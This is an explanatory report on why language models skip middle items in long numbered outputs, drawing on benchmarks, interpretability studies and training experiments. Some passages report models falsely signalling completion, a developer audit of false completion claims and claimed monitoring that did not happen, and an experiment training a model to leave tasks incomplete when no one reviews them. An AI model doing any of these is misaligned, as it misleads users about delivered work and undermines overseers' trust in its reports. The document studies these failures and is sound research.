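# Skipped intermediate items in long sequential output from language models

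## What does it mean for a model to skip the middle of a sequence?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a request. People often ask one for a long numbered sequence, such as a novel in forty chapters, a diary with an entry for every day, or all the moves that solve a puzzle. Sometimes the reply begins properly, jumps from an early item to a much later one, and ends as though it were complete. Suppose somebody asks for ten numbered steps for repainting a wooden door and gets this:

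- Step 1. Take the door off its hinges and unscrew the handle.
- Step 2. Sand both sides until the old gloss is dull.
- Step 3. Wipe off the dust with a damp cloth and let the wood dry.
- Step 10. Screw the handle back on and rehang the door.

The list leaves out painting the door. But each of the four steps is sensible, and step 10 reads like a last step, so someone who glances at the top and bottom of the list could easily think it is complete.

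That jump is a skip. If the requested items are numbered from 1 to *N*, an output contains a skip when some item *k* is missing but at least one item before it and at least one item after it are present. In the door example, *k* can be any number from 4 to 9.

The item a model skips to is usually the last one, but it doesn't have to be. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, that had to list the seven matching panels in a strip of ten pictures. In 3.2% of its answers, the model skipped the next matching panel and answered from a later one, and 86.5% of those skips passed over a single panel. The model never stopped early in that task, so a model can skip items without any tendency to stop early.

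He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, call the behaviour "section skipping" and give a much larger example. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba whose parameters anyone can download, for a forty-day diary. It instead wrote a fantasy story with ten chapters in order, then skipped 29 chapters and wrote chapter 40. In chapter 10 the heroine, Lila, founds a museum, and in chapter 40 she sits in its grand hall as her final years approach. Without the chapter numbers, a reader might take the gap for an ordinary leap in time.

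### How a model writes, and how it stops

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling*, describe them as predicting the next token within a fixed context window. At step *t* the model computes a score $s_{t,j}$ for every token *j* in its vocabulary *V*, using the request and everything it has written so far. Software then turns the scores into probabilities:

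$$p_t(j)=\frac{e^{s_{t,j}}}{\sum_{k\in V}e^{s_{t,k}}}$$

The decoding procedure picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities.

Stopping works the same way. The vocabulary includes a special token that marks the end of the output. It gets a score along with all the others each time the software picks a token, and the output ends when the software picks it. Nothing in the loop compares the text with the request. If a model tracks how many steps it has written about the door, it does so while computing the scores, and the tracking can go wrong there. The skip happens at one point, the number after step 3, where the software picked "10" instead of "4". Every later score depends on text that includes "Step 10", so it is not surprising that the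 output ends soon afterwards.

Two external limits can also end an output. The context window is the maximum amount of text, including both request and reply, that the model can take into account at once. The output limit applies only to the reply and is much smaller. OpenAI's model page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for the input and 128,000 for the output. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a context window of 1 million tokens and an output limit of 128,000 for each of its four latest models. A developer can set a lower output limit for a single request with a setting that OpenAI calls max_output_tokens.

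Forty chapters of 200 words each come to 8,000 words, or under 11,000 tokens at the usual rate of about four tokens to three English words. That is well within current output limits. The Qwen2.5-7B story also departed from the sequence early, at around token 750 according to He et al.

When a reply ends, the provider's API (the interface other software uses to call the model) returns a short code indicating why it ended. OpenAI's *Class ChatCompletion.Choice.FinishReason* defines "stop" as a natural stopping point and "length" as reaching the maximum number of tokens. The equivalents in Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* are STOP and MAX_TOKENS. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists "end_turn" for a natural end and "max_tokens" for the output limit, with a separate code for a reply that fills the context window.

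The code for a natural end records only how the output ended, not whether the task is done. Anthropic documents empty replies marked "end_turn". Developers can also specify a stop sequence, a string at which the software halts the output. OpenAI and Google report that case under the ordinary "stop" code, while Anthropic reports it separately. Either way, if the stop sequence is the phrase that was supposed to follow the last item, a reply that skips items in the middle still triggers it and appears to have ended normally.

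Researchers with thousands of long replies to grade often use an LLM judge for some of the grading. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's output or find faults in it. He and colleagues used one to score free-form writing from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including relevance and coherence.

### Five ways to fail the same request

A skip is one of several ways in which the door instructions could come back incomplete. The table uses OpenAI's finish reasons.

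| Failure | What the reply might contain | How it ends | Finish reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | Steps 1, 2, 3 and 10 | Like a finished list | "stop" |
| Early stop | Steps 1, 2 and 3 | After a whole step, perhaps with a friendly closing line | "stop" |
| Truncation | Steps 1 to 6 and part of step 7 | Usually in mid-sentence | "length" |
| Repetition | Steps 1 to 3, then the same phrases over and over | Often only at the token limit | Often "length" |
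| Stubs | All ten numbers, with nothing under 4 to 9 | Like a finished list | "stop" |

An early stop leaves the end of the sequence missing, so checking for the last item is enough to detect it. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for eight to ten challenges in aligning AI with human values. It gave five and stopped, with no sign that anything was missing. They call this "premature truncation", which is confusing because no limit cut the answer off. Qwen2.5-7B stopped early in a stranger way in another of the diary runs that He and colleagues print. It wrote three chapters of a fantasy story, then wrote a follow-up question in the user's voice asking for more detail about the story's creatures, and then stopped.

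Truncation is the easiest of the five to catch, because the API reports it. *LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026), which tested how well nine models format documents, capped every reply at 7,168 tokens and discarded those marked "length". This sensibly avoids counting a cut-off document as a badly formatted one, but it would not catch replies with skips, which are normally marked "stop".

Repetition can keep an output growing long after it has stopped making progress. In one example from He and colleagues, chapters 1 to 18 of a story are normal, chapters 19 and 20 decay into strings of loosely related words, and chapter 21 keeps repeating phrases of praise such as "greatly esteemed" and "highly revered". A loop like this may run until it hits the token limit. The finish reason will then be "length", and raising the limit will mostly produce more repetition.

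Stubs are the problem most similar to skips. The reply has a heading for every item, so the numbering has no gap, but some headings have little or none of the required content beneath them. How much content an item needs depends on the request. "Step 5. Prime the door." is enough for a checklist, but it is a stub if the user wanted a paragraph on each step.

A reply can both skip items and be truncated. For example, it could jump from chapter 10 to chapter 40 and then hit the token limit halfway through chapter 40. The finish reason would show only the truncation, so it is safer to check separately whether the output finished and whether every item is present.

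### Silent omission and disclosed abbreviation

If the door instructions included the line "Steps 4 to 9: prime and paint the door in the usual way" between steps 3 and 10, the same six steps would be missing, but the reader could see that and ask for them. This is a disclosed abbreviation, an omission marked in the output. Whether it is good enough depends on what the instructions are for. The original version is a silent omission because it contains no notice of the gap.

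The distinction between silent and disclosed omissions also applies when a model stops early. GPT-4o silently omitted three of the eight challenges requested. Ending the list with "these are five of the eight you asked for" would have disclosed the omission. He and colleagues saw models break off a long document with polite lines such as "I hope these sections are helpful", which sound like conclusions but don't disclose what is missing.

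The Lila story is worse than a silent omission because it falsely signals that the document is complete. The instructions required the model to keep going until all forty entries were complete and then write an end marker, the word "finished" between rows of asterisks. They also ruled out any "interruptions or omissions in the narrative", so even an openly acknowledged abbreviation would have violated them. The output has the marker straight after chapter 40, so anyone relying on the marker would conclude that all forty entries were there.

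### The word "lazy"

Much of the writing on this subject calls such outputs lazy. The word is convenient, but researchers apply it to quite different behaviour:

- Ma and Liu use it for answers that end too soon or cover only some parts of a request.
- Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, a test of whether 26 models could write to a specified length, count it as a lazy strategy when a model falsely claims that it cannot follow the instruction. The user at least learns that something is wrong.
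- He and colleagues apply it to the jump from chapter 10 to chapter 40.
- Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use it for doing a task on some of the items in a list and leaving the others undone.

These terms all describe the output. In everyday speech, "laziness" also explains it. A lazy person could do the work but would rather avoid the effort. To show that a model is lazy in this sense, a researcher would need evidence that it could have produced the missing items and that it left them out because of something like avoiding effort.

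Ma and Liu have some evidence of the first kind. GPT-4o wrote 326 words when they asked for a 1,000-word essay, and 988 when they added an instruction to be as detailed and exhaustive as possible, so it could write the longer essay. They also raised the randomness of the sampling, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the instruction. When they made the same changes for the list of challenges, the answer shrank from 299 words to 269. Ma and Liu hypothesize that the answers were short because training on human ratings taught the models to prefer brevity. He et al. describe a "lazy" shortcut, but they call the internal measurements behind that account correlational.

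To test a method for detecting hidden behaviour, Kane and colleagues made a lazy model by training Qwen3-8B, another small Alibaba model, to leave tasks incomplete whenever its instructions indicated that nobody would review the reply. The experiment shows that training can produce partial completion on cue. The researchers know why their model is lazy, which is unusual, but their result is not evidence that ordinary models leave items out for a similar reason. "Lazy" is best read as a label for incomplete work, whatever the cause.

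### Missing items and unwritten reasoning

Giving a short answer without writing down the steps behind it is different from skipping items in a sequence. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With seven discs, the shortest solution takes $2^7-1=127$ moves. If a user asks how many moves are necessary, "127" is a complete answer. If the user asks for every move and the model lists moves 1 to 10 and then move 127, it has skipped 116 items.

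Whether a model has skipped items depends on the output the user asked to see. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may be patchy, or the provider may hide it. Gaps there can matter a great deal to somebody trying to work out how the model reached its answer, but this report does not count them as skips. If the user asks for a full list of 127 moves and the model works through them all in its reasoning but prints only eleven, it has still skipped 116.

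## What has been observed, and how common is it?

The Lila story is the most fully documented skip in a long text. The paper by He and colleagues lists the request as a forty-day diary for a man called Jeff, with the date and a short description for each day. Qwen2.5-7B instead wrote a fantasy novel about Lila called *Echoes of Eternity*, and the printed extracts contain neither Jeff nor a dated entry. The paper prints chapters 1 and 2 and omits chapters 3 to 9, with a note that the model wrote them correctly. It then prints chapter 10, followed directly by chapter 40 and the end marker, so chapters 11 to 39 are missing.

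The wrong genre may be a labelling mistake by the researchers. Their prompts end with the first line of the document the model is meant to continue. That line is a heading for day 1 in the diary prompt and an empty title line in the story prompt. The Lila reply opens with a title line, so the model may have received the story prompt, which would make a novel the correct genre. Skipping items is an error under either prompt, because both ask for every item.

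Two other runs of a forty-section diary request failed differently. In the one that ended with a question in the user's voice, Qwen2.5-7B stopped after three chapters. In the other, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote its early sections properly and then began repeating itself. He et al. chose all three runs as illustrations, so the one skip among them doesn't show how often skipping happens.

### How VOLTBench tests long sequences

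The runs come from VOLTBench, a benchmark that He and colleagues built to measure how much a model's long outputs vary when the same request is repeated. Its four writing tasks are a story, a diary, a series of customer-service dialogues and a floor-by-floor description of a building. Its four structured tasks are to write Python functions, user profiles, company profiles and mathematical formulas. Each task has simple and complex versions in English and Chinese, with requested lengths of 5 to 500 sections. The length scores imply a target of 200 words per section in the story task, so the longest story request is for 100,000 words.

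The researchers say they ran each prompt five times. Every prompt carries the same ban on omissions as the diary request.

The tested models were released between mid-2024 and spring 2025. They included GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two DeepSeek models, and several small models with downloadable parameters. One of the small models, LongWriter-8B, is Meta's Llama 3.1-8B with extra training for long outputs.

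According to He and colleagues, models failed in about half of cases when asked for up to 50 sections, and all models failed when asked for more. They don't define failure precisely, but the section counts in their tables fit the claim. The table below gives the average number of sections each model wrote, with the number requested at the top of each column.

| Model | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
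|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 | 41.67 | 7.00 | 23.33 | 19.33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.00 | 8.33 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 | 3.00 | 4.33 | 4.67 | 3.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 | 50.00 | 20.67 | 16.67 | 9.33 |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 5.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 36.67 | 40.75 | 8.00 | 10.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.00 | 10.00 | 10.50 | 15.00 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 1.00 |
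| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 | 43.33 | 10.33 | 8.33 | 3.00 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4.33 | 5.33 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 4.33 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| LongWriter-8B | 3.00 | 7.00 | 15.25 | 38.75 | 45.00 | 31.75 | 16.50 |

Of the 36 averages for requests of up to 50 sections, 18 match the number requested, but the share that match falls steeply as requests get longer. Seven of the nine models delivered all 5 sections, six delivered all 10, four delivered all 20, and only DeepSeek-V3 delivered all 50.

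Models often wrote fewer sections when asked for more. GPT-4o mini wrote about 42 sections when asked for 50 but only 7 when asked for 100. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all 20 when asked for 20 but an average of 3 when asked for 50. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two sections whenever it was asked for 50 or more.

Output limits can't explain most of the missing text. When asked for 100 sections of 200 words each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an average of 176 words in total and Qwen2.5-7B wrote 445, so their replies ended long before any such limit. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) points out that earlier GPT models in particular had practical limits on response length, which would have made this request difficult for them.

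He et al. tested Qwen2.5-7B on a 50-section task at three levels of sampling randomness. Even at the lowest level, the model stopped after about 1,300 words, so unlucky sampling alone doesn't explain the early stopping.

Models generally wrote more sections for structured tasks than for free writing, and all of them did very badly on the dialogues.

### How many of these failures were skips?

He and colleagues describe two main ways in which models failed, stopping early and skipping sections, but give no separate rate for either. We can't tell the two apart from the section counts, because a reply with chapters 1 to 10 and chapter 40 counts as 11 sections, and so does a reply that stops after chapter 11. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two sections, for example, could be chapters 1 and 2 or chapters 1 and 100.

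They could also be disclosed abbreviations. According to He and colleagues, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have responded to the 500-section request with a summary or outline because the full task was beyond them. The replies may have said so, but the paper prints none of them, so a reader can't check.

One hint about the proportions comes from the models whose output lengths varied most, such as LongWriter-8B and Falcon3-Mamba-7B. When the researchers read those outputs, they found mainly early stops and repetitive loops. This suggests skips were a minority of the failures in those models, but it is little evidence about the others.

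Another part of VOLTBench comes closer to testing what happens deep inside a sequence. The prompt attaches requirements to randomly chosen sections, such as a keyword to include or a required first letter. A missing section can't meet its requirement. In the 500-section version, 100 sections had requirements, and no model satisfied more than 40 of them. But the published results give only the number of successes at each length, so they don't distinguish failures caused by a skip in the middle from those caused by an early stop or by a section that is present but doesn't meet its requirement.

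### Where the VOLTBench figures disagree

Several of the published numbers are hard to reconcile:

- Five runs can't produce an average of 10.33 sections, because an average of five whole numbers must end in .0, .2, .4, .6 or .8. Qwen2.5-7B's average and its standard deviation of 2.05 are what three runs of 8, 10 and 13 sections would give. LongWriter-8B's average of 31.75 would fit four runs.
- Qwen2.5-7B averages 43.33 sections on the 50-section request in one table and 14.2 in another that uses greedy decoding. The decoding method might account for that. At 100 sections, however, the two tables give the same result, 445 words and 10.3 sections, which is odd for such different methods.
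- The discussion of the story task credits LongWriter-8B with successfully reaching 500 sections. The table for that request gives it an average of 16.50.
- Llama 3.1-8B has a length accuracy of 1.7% on the 100-section task in one table and 48.3% in another.
- The discussion of the user-profile task describes Llama 3.1-8B as almost perfectly matching the requested number of profiles in simple English prompts. That contradicts the statement that all models failed above 50 sections.
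- A table covering the diary and formula tasks gives Qwen2.5-7B an average of 79.33 sections out of 100, with a standard deviation of 29.23. Runs of 100, 100 and 38 sections would give exactly those figures, and two of them would have had the full number.

The scoring of the structured tasks raises a similar problem. He et al. define accuracy as the number of correct sections divided by the number required. By that definition, Qwen2.5-7B's 99.8% on the 100-function coding task means it wrote nearly all the functions correctly. But their commentary treats the score as the accuracy of about ten functions. The tables pair a writing task with a structured one and don't label which task the section counts describe, so it is hard to tell which reading is right.

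These disagreements make the claim of universal failure above 50 sections doubtful for the structured tasks and possibly for the diary. The decline with length is better supported, because every model in the table delivered a smaller share of 100 sections than of 10, usually by a wide margin. Rounding or one or two lost runs would not change that. Individual averages, such as 10.33, are best treated as approximate.

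### An attempt to measure laziness

In December 2025, Ma and Liu tested how much of a request models leave undone. They asked for the list of alignment challenges, the 1,000-word essay, and an explanation of several named topics in quantum mechanics. They ran each request twice, once with greedy decoding and once with an added instruction to be exhaustive. They say the study covers three models, but they name only GPT-4o and DeepSeek's models for this experiment.

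All five results printed for the greedy condition fall short of the request. GPT-4o missed two of the five quantum topics. DeepSeek's reasoning model wrote 130 words when asked for a 1,000-word essay, and 712 when told to be exhaustive. Both models covered superposition and the double-slit experiment, then ended without discussing Bell inequalities, which the request had named.

These are early stops and dropped topics, and Ma and Liu report no jump to a final item. Their requests were poorly suited to finding one, because only the list of challenges had items to count and it asked for no more than ten. Five results from three prompts are also too few to establish a general rate of incomplete answers. Their automatic coverage score is a poor guide to missing items because it checks for expected keywords and related ideas. GPT-4o's list of challenges scored 0.90 out of 1 with five of the eight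 items.

Two further experiments looked for other faults and didn't find them. In one, Ma and Liu tested whether greedy decoding was making a model miss an answer that the model itself rated as more probable. They gave GPT-4o mini a puzzle about two trains and compared the log-probability of its own answer, *A*, with that of a reference solution, *B*:

$$\log P(B)-\log P(A)=-52.63-(-32.84)=-19.79$$

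The negative result means the model gave its own answer the higher probability. But that answer was already correct, so this puzzle could not have revealed a better one the model had passed over. The result is also weak evidence about long lists, where a single unlikely number can lead to errors in the rest of the text.

In the other experiment, the researchers gave each model twelve facts or rules to remember, followed by up to 200 turns of conversation that each contained 400 to 800 words of distracting text. GPT-4o still got all twelve right when its test ended at turn 142, and DeepSeek's model still did at turn 200.

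A model therefore doesn't inevitably lose track of its instructions when a lot of text intervenes. But the test was easier than writing a long sequence in one important way, because GPT-4o often restated the facts at each turn, which kept a recent copy nearby. A model writing forty chapters has to produce new material each time and work out what comes next.

### What is known about newer models

Most of the models above are well behind those now in use, and newer ones write much longer texts. In *Lost in Stories* (2026), a study of consistency errors in long stories, GPT-4o averaged 1,241 words per story, GPT-5 9,050, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 8,929. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* reports a similar difference, with essays averaging about 313,000 characters for GPT-5 and 28,000 for GPT-4o mini. The paper's published prompt asked for a story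 in twenty parts and told the model to deliver it part by part, so it did not test whether a model can write every part in a single reply.

Some current models have the opposite problem and write too much. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, limited each brief to 3,000 words. Claude Opus 5 exceeded the limit in 27 of 30 briefs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in all 30, while GPT-6 Astra stayed within it in all 50 at the same reasoning setting.

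The very short replies in VOLTBench are therefore a poor guide to how much a current model will write. A model that writes more can still skip items. For example, a 9,000-word story can have a gap in its chapter numbers.

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a long-sequence test of current models in *One Sequence Is Enough*. They asked for 294 integers between 1 and 355 in one reply, with the aim of identifying a model from the numbers it chooses. They collected 5,036 usable answers from 51 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and a version of Gemini 4. Of these, 4,596 had exactly 294 integers and 440 had more.

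That accuracy is impressive for an unnumbered list, but it comes from a filtered sample. Meng and colleagues excluded every answer with fewer than 294 valid integers and don't report how many they excluded. They also chose the 51 models partly by how many usable answers each had supplied. The integers were supposed to be arbitrary, so none could be out of sequence. The study shows that all 51 models can produce a list of this length in one reply, but not how often they fail to.

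Long-output benchmarks often include tasks in which skipping an item would lower the score but would not be reported separately. *LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, on outputs of up to 8,000 tokens. One task was to simulate a simple machine step by step, and the score was the share of steps that matched the correct sequence. Another was to write a long dictionary with a particular entry at a specified position. Skipping steps or entries would lower the score in either task, but so would getting a step wrong or misplacing the entry. The best overall score was 54.56%, by DeepSeek-R1. Xiao and colleagues also found that reasoning models often failed to finish reasoning and so produced truncated answers, which would also lower their scores.

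Models still omit items when they have to list the members of a set. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that models were much better at judging whether something belongs to a set than at writing out the whole set in one pass. Their main error in writing it out was leaving out valid members, and in a collection of real production data, omissions outnumbered wrongly included members by about ten to one. These omissions are not skips in a sequence, because a set has no numbering to follow, and a model that makes them may still write a numbered sequence correctly.

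Developers' own reports contain related evidence on unfinished work. Anthropic found in an automated audit that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. The failures of an earlier model that thezvi describes in *Claude Opus 4.8*, a newsletter post about that model's system card, include incomplete solutions and a claim to be watching over code changes when it wasn't. Skipping items in a sequence and still writing the end marker would also be a false claim of completion, but these findings cover many kinds of task and don't isolate missing numbered items.

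Some newer writing systems are built so that the model can't skip chapters this way. The system in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) requests one chapter at a time, and a controller checks each chapter's length before accepting it. Stories from such a system can't show whether the underlying model would jump from chapter 10 to chapter 40 if it wrote the whole book in one reply.

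None of these studies measures how often a current frontier model skips items in a long numbered sequence.

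## Why would a model jump to the end?

Nobody has established why Qwen2.5-7B went from chapter 10 of the Lila story straight to chapter 40. Researchers have suggested several causes for skips and related failures, but the evidence is uneven. The most careful experiment on skipping used strips of pictures instead of long texts. There is also research on long texts, but the most careful experiment there explains why replies are short, not why they jump to the last item.

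### Attention to the request

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. A head gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much it contributes, and the weights add up to 1.

He and colleagues used these weights to follow how strongly a model drew on its instructions as it wrote. They marked the tokens in the prompt that state its constraints, then averaged the weight on those tokens over all heads and layers. If *C* is the set of marked tokens, *H* the number of heads in a layer and *L* the number of layers, the measure at step *t* is

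$$\bar{\alpha}^{(t)}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\;\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}\;\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{(l,t)}_{h,j}$$

where $A^{(l,t)}_{h,j}$ is the weight that head *h* in layer *l* gives to prompt token *j*.

On the forty-section diary request, the measure peaks at the start of each new section and falls in between. In the run that skipped, the peaks came at regular intervals until about token 750. An abnormally large spike followed, and the next section the model wrote was the last one. On the same request, Qwen2.5-3B had regular peaks for about 1,500 tokens, after which its attention to the constraints fell almost to zero and the text became repetitive.

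The large spike just before the skip could have caused it, or it could reflect the model copying the number 40 from the prompt into a heading. Copying would require attention to the prompt, whatever made 40 the next number. This second explanation is simpler, but the measure can't separate the two because it averages over every constraint token and every head. A few heads attending strongly to "40" could look the same as many heads attending a little more to all the instructions.

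Another of the paper's experiments also leaves the direction of cause unclear. He and colleagues tested a method that raises the score of the next heading once a section is long enough, and sharp attention peaks appeared at the start of all forty sections. The method changes scores only after the model has computed them, so it can affect attention only through the headings it adds to the text. He and colleagues conclude that the headings refocus the model, but the peaks could also be a by-product of starting a section.

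The main text of the paper calls the traces "diagnostic, correlational evidence" and lists other possible causes, including the lengths of the training examples and limits on how well models handle distant positions. An appendix goes further, naming the spike as the underlying cause and describing the skip as a shortcut to the final item. Nothing in the paper supports this stronger claim. The researchers did not alter the attention at token 750 to see whether the skip went away, and they show a trace for only one skip.

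Attention also can't explain all the failures in VOLTBench. Falcon3-Mamba-7B has no attention heads, and it too fell far short on long requests.

He et al. also suggest that models stop early because the text outgrows the context window and pushes out the instructions. But neither explanation fits the timing of the failures. The three-chapter story that ended with a question in the user's voice was only 313 tokens long.

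They also suggest that a model's internal state drifts away from its starting point. To measure this, they compared the state of Qwen2.5-7B at token 100 with its state later in a long run, on a scale where 1 means no change of direction. The similarity was 0.87 at token 1,000, then fell to 0.51 by token 4,000 and 0.30 by token 5,000. Drift may matter late in a long output, but the Lila skip came at about token 750, before most of the change. At token 1,000, the run with forced headings had drifted slightly further, to 0.84.

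The attention traces are therefore weak evidence about why the model jumped to the end. They show where something unusual happened in one run, and could help researchers decide where to intervene.

### Choosing the wrong next item

*How VLMs Plan What's Next*, a November 2026 study of picture strips, examined many skips and gave a tested explanation of how the model does the task when it succeeds. Each panel of a strip showed a shape with a letter inside. Qwen3-VL-8B had to list the letters inside one kind of shape, such as stars, from left to right. On ten-panel strips, it wrote 75.8% of its lists without an error. Skips were its most common mistake, occurring in 3.2% of its answers.

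The researchers worked out the normal process on shorter strips of six panels. Their main method was to copy part of the model's internal state from one run into another and see how the next answer changed. One experiment tested how the model records its progress. In the first run, it had written the letters from panels 2 and 4. In the second, it had written nothing yet, and the matching panels were 1, 2, 3 and 6. The researchers copied the state at the latest comma from the first run into the second. There were three possible results:

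- If the state recorded a count of two answers, the model would pass over two matches and answer from panel 3.
- If it recorded which panels were done, the model would answer from panel 1, which was not one of them.
- If it recorded a position, "done up to panel 4", the model would answer from panel 6.

When the researchers copied the state from layer 20 of the model's 36 layers, the model answered from panel 6 in 98.4% of cases. When they copied states from layers 13 to 18, it usually answered from panel 3. The model apparently works out a count first and then a position.

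From experiments like this, the researchers identified two steps that the model repeats for every answer. It computes how far along the strip it is, then selects the nearest unwritten match beyond that point. It has to reconstruct its place from the text each time because a transformer can't keep a running tally and update it after each item. What it computes for one token in one layer can reach later tokens only in higher layers, so after enough updates it would run out of layers.

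The researchers then looked at both steps in the skips on the ten-panel strips. In every skip, the attention heads that link a written letter to its panel focused on the correct panel. The record of the last panel was also nearly always intact. A probe, a simple model trained to read information from internal states, recovered it in 92.1% of skips and 97.5% of correct answers.

The model went wrong in choosing the next item. The attention heads that look up the next letter focused on the correct panel in 25.4% of skips, compared with 95.6% of correct answers. In 68.3% of skips, they focused on the later panel whose letter the model then wrote.

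This is the best available evidence about how a skip happens, but it has a gap. The researchers intervened to establish the two steps but only observed the natural skips. They also caused skips on the six-panel strips in two ways. When they hid the next matching panel, the model moved on to the following one in 84.8% of cases. When they copied in a record that marked the first matching panel as done, the model passed over it in 91.0% of cases, although it had never written that panel's letter. A false record can therefore also cause a skip, but it wasn't the usual problem when the model skipped on its own.

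The model rarely went back to write a panel it had skipped. It did so in 0.5% of answers, or about once for every six skips.

Several things may not carry over to long texts:

- The panels are all there in the image from the start, so the model only has to find the next one. A chapter doesn't exist until the model writes it.
- The panels have no numbers. In a numbered text, the last heading shows where the model is, and the next number follows from it.
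- Most skips passed over a single panel. None of the published results describes anything like a jump over 29 items to the last one.
- The strips are synthetic, the lists have only seven items, and the analysis of skips covers one fairly small model.

A model can probably have an accurate record of the last item it wrote and still choose the wrong one to write next. For example, evidence that it has recorded finishing chapter 10 doesn't guarantee that it will write chapter 11 next.

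### Losing count

The record itself might fail in a much longer sequence. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan tested how far 126 versions of language models could count. They gave each one a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a", and asked how many there were. They started with about 32 items and used 16 random lengths at each stage. If the average error was under 5% of the length, they moved on to longer rows. Otherwise, they narrowed down the point of failure.

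A model typically gave the exact count within its limit. Beyond the limit, its answers jumped abruptly to round numbers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when the true count was far from them. Newer models often had higher limits, but every model's limit was well below the length of text it could accept.

Dai and Fan also examined the internal states of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with downloadable parameters. It made its first mistake at 27 items, then kept answering 60 and later 100. While it was counting correctly, its internal state changed linearly with the number of items along one direction. This pattern disappeared when the answers went wrong. Replacing the states with ones from a row of a different length changed the model's answer, so the states helped produce it. But moving the state back to where the linear pattern predicted it should be did not reliably correct a failed count.

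The same explanation might apply to skips. The model may lose its place after chapter 10 and fall back on the most prominent number available, the 40 in the request. Dai and Fan found that doing other work can make counting worse, and writing a story could have the same effect. GPT-5.4 mini made larger errors when it had to solve a reasoning or coding problem while counting than when the prompt contained an equal length of irrelevant code.

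Unlike the rows of identical items, the chapters are numbered, so someone who loses count can check the last number instead of starting again. Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025), in *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*, tested how much difference this makes. They asked models including GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro either to count the letters or words in a row or to write a row of a given length, from 10 to 100 items. Some prompts told the model to count explicitly, using numbers or other marks to keep track. Others gave no advice about counting, allowed only "mental" counting, or banned counting.

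None of the models counted systematically unless told to. With that instruction, the best ones wrote rows of the right length almost every time, but they still struggled to count a row that somebody else had written. This helps reconcile the results with Dai and Fan's finding that extra reasoning did little to raise a model's limit. Their models had to count an existing row, whereas a model writing forty chapters can number them as it writes.

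Hou and colleagues also examined the internal states of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, as it produced its rows. When it counted "mentally", the main patterns in its states rose or fell steadily with the number of items, as a tally would. When it wrote numbers, these patterns showed no steady trend, and the largest dipped at every multiple of ten. The researchers suggest that the model was chaining, or getting each number from the one it had just written without keeping a separate tally. This interpretation is based on the main patterns in a single model, and other parts of its state might still have tracked the total.

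If numbered chapters work by chaining, the model only needs to find the last heading and write the next number, without keeping a running count. That should have been easy in the Lila story. Its ten chapters took about 750 tokens, or roughly 75 each, so the heading for chapter 10 was close by when the model wrote "Chapter 40".

Loss of count is therefore a weak explanation for that skip. It is more plausible when the items have no numbers, or when each one is so long that the previous heading is thousands of tokens back. Chaining also has a weakness, because each number depends heavily on the previous one, so the model may continue from a wrong number. If that number is also the final one requested, no items remain to be written after it.

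### Short training examples

Developers usually train a language model first on a huge collection of documents and then on a smaller set of example requests and replies. The second stage is called supervised fine-tuning. If nearly all the example replies are short, the model may learn to write short replies even when someone asks for a long one.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LongWriter*. They first asked eight models of the time for articles of up to 30,000 words. Each model's longest article was about 2,000 words, and none hit an output limit. The researchers then fine-tuned GLM-4-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on three versions of a set of about 180,000 examples. The first version left out replies over 500 words, the second those over 1,000 and the third those over 2,000.

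| Longest example reply | Share of examples kept | Longest output after training |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | About 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | About 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | About 1,800 words |

The last two rows are the most convincing evidence that the maximum length of the examples made the difference. Those training sets were almost the same size, but the longest output doubled, so the number of examples could hardly explain the change.

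This is strong evidence about short replies because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the effect. They also had GPT-4o plan long documents and write them one paragraph at a time, producing 6,000 examples of roughly 2,000 to 32,000 words. Training with these examples enabled models to write more than 10,000 words in one reply.

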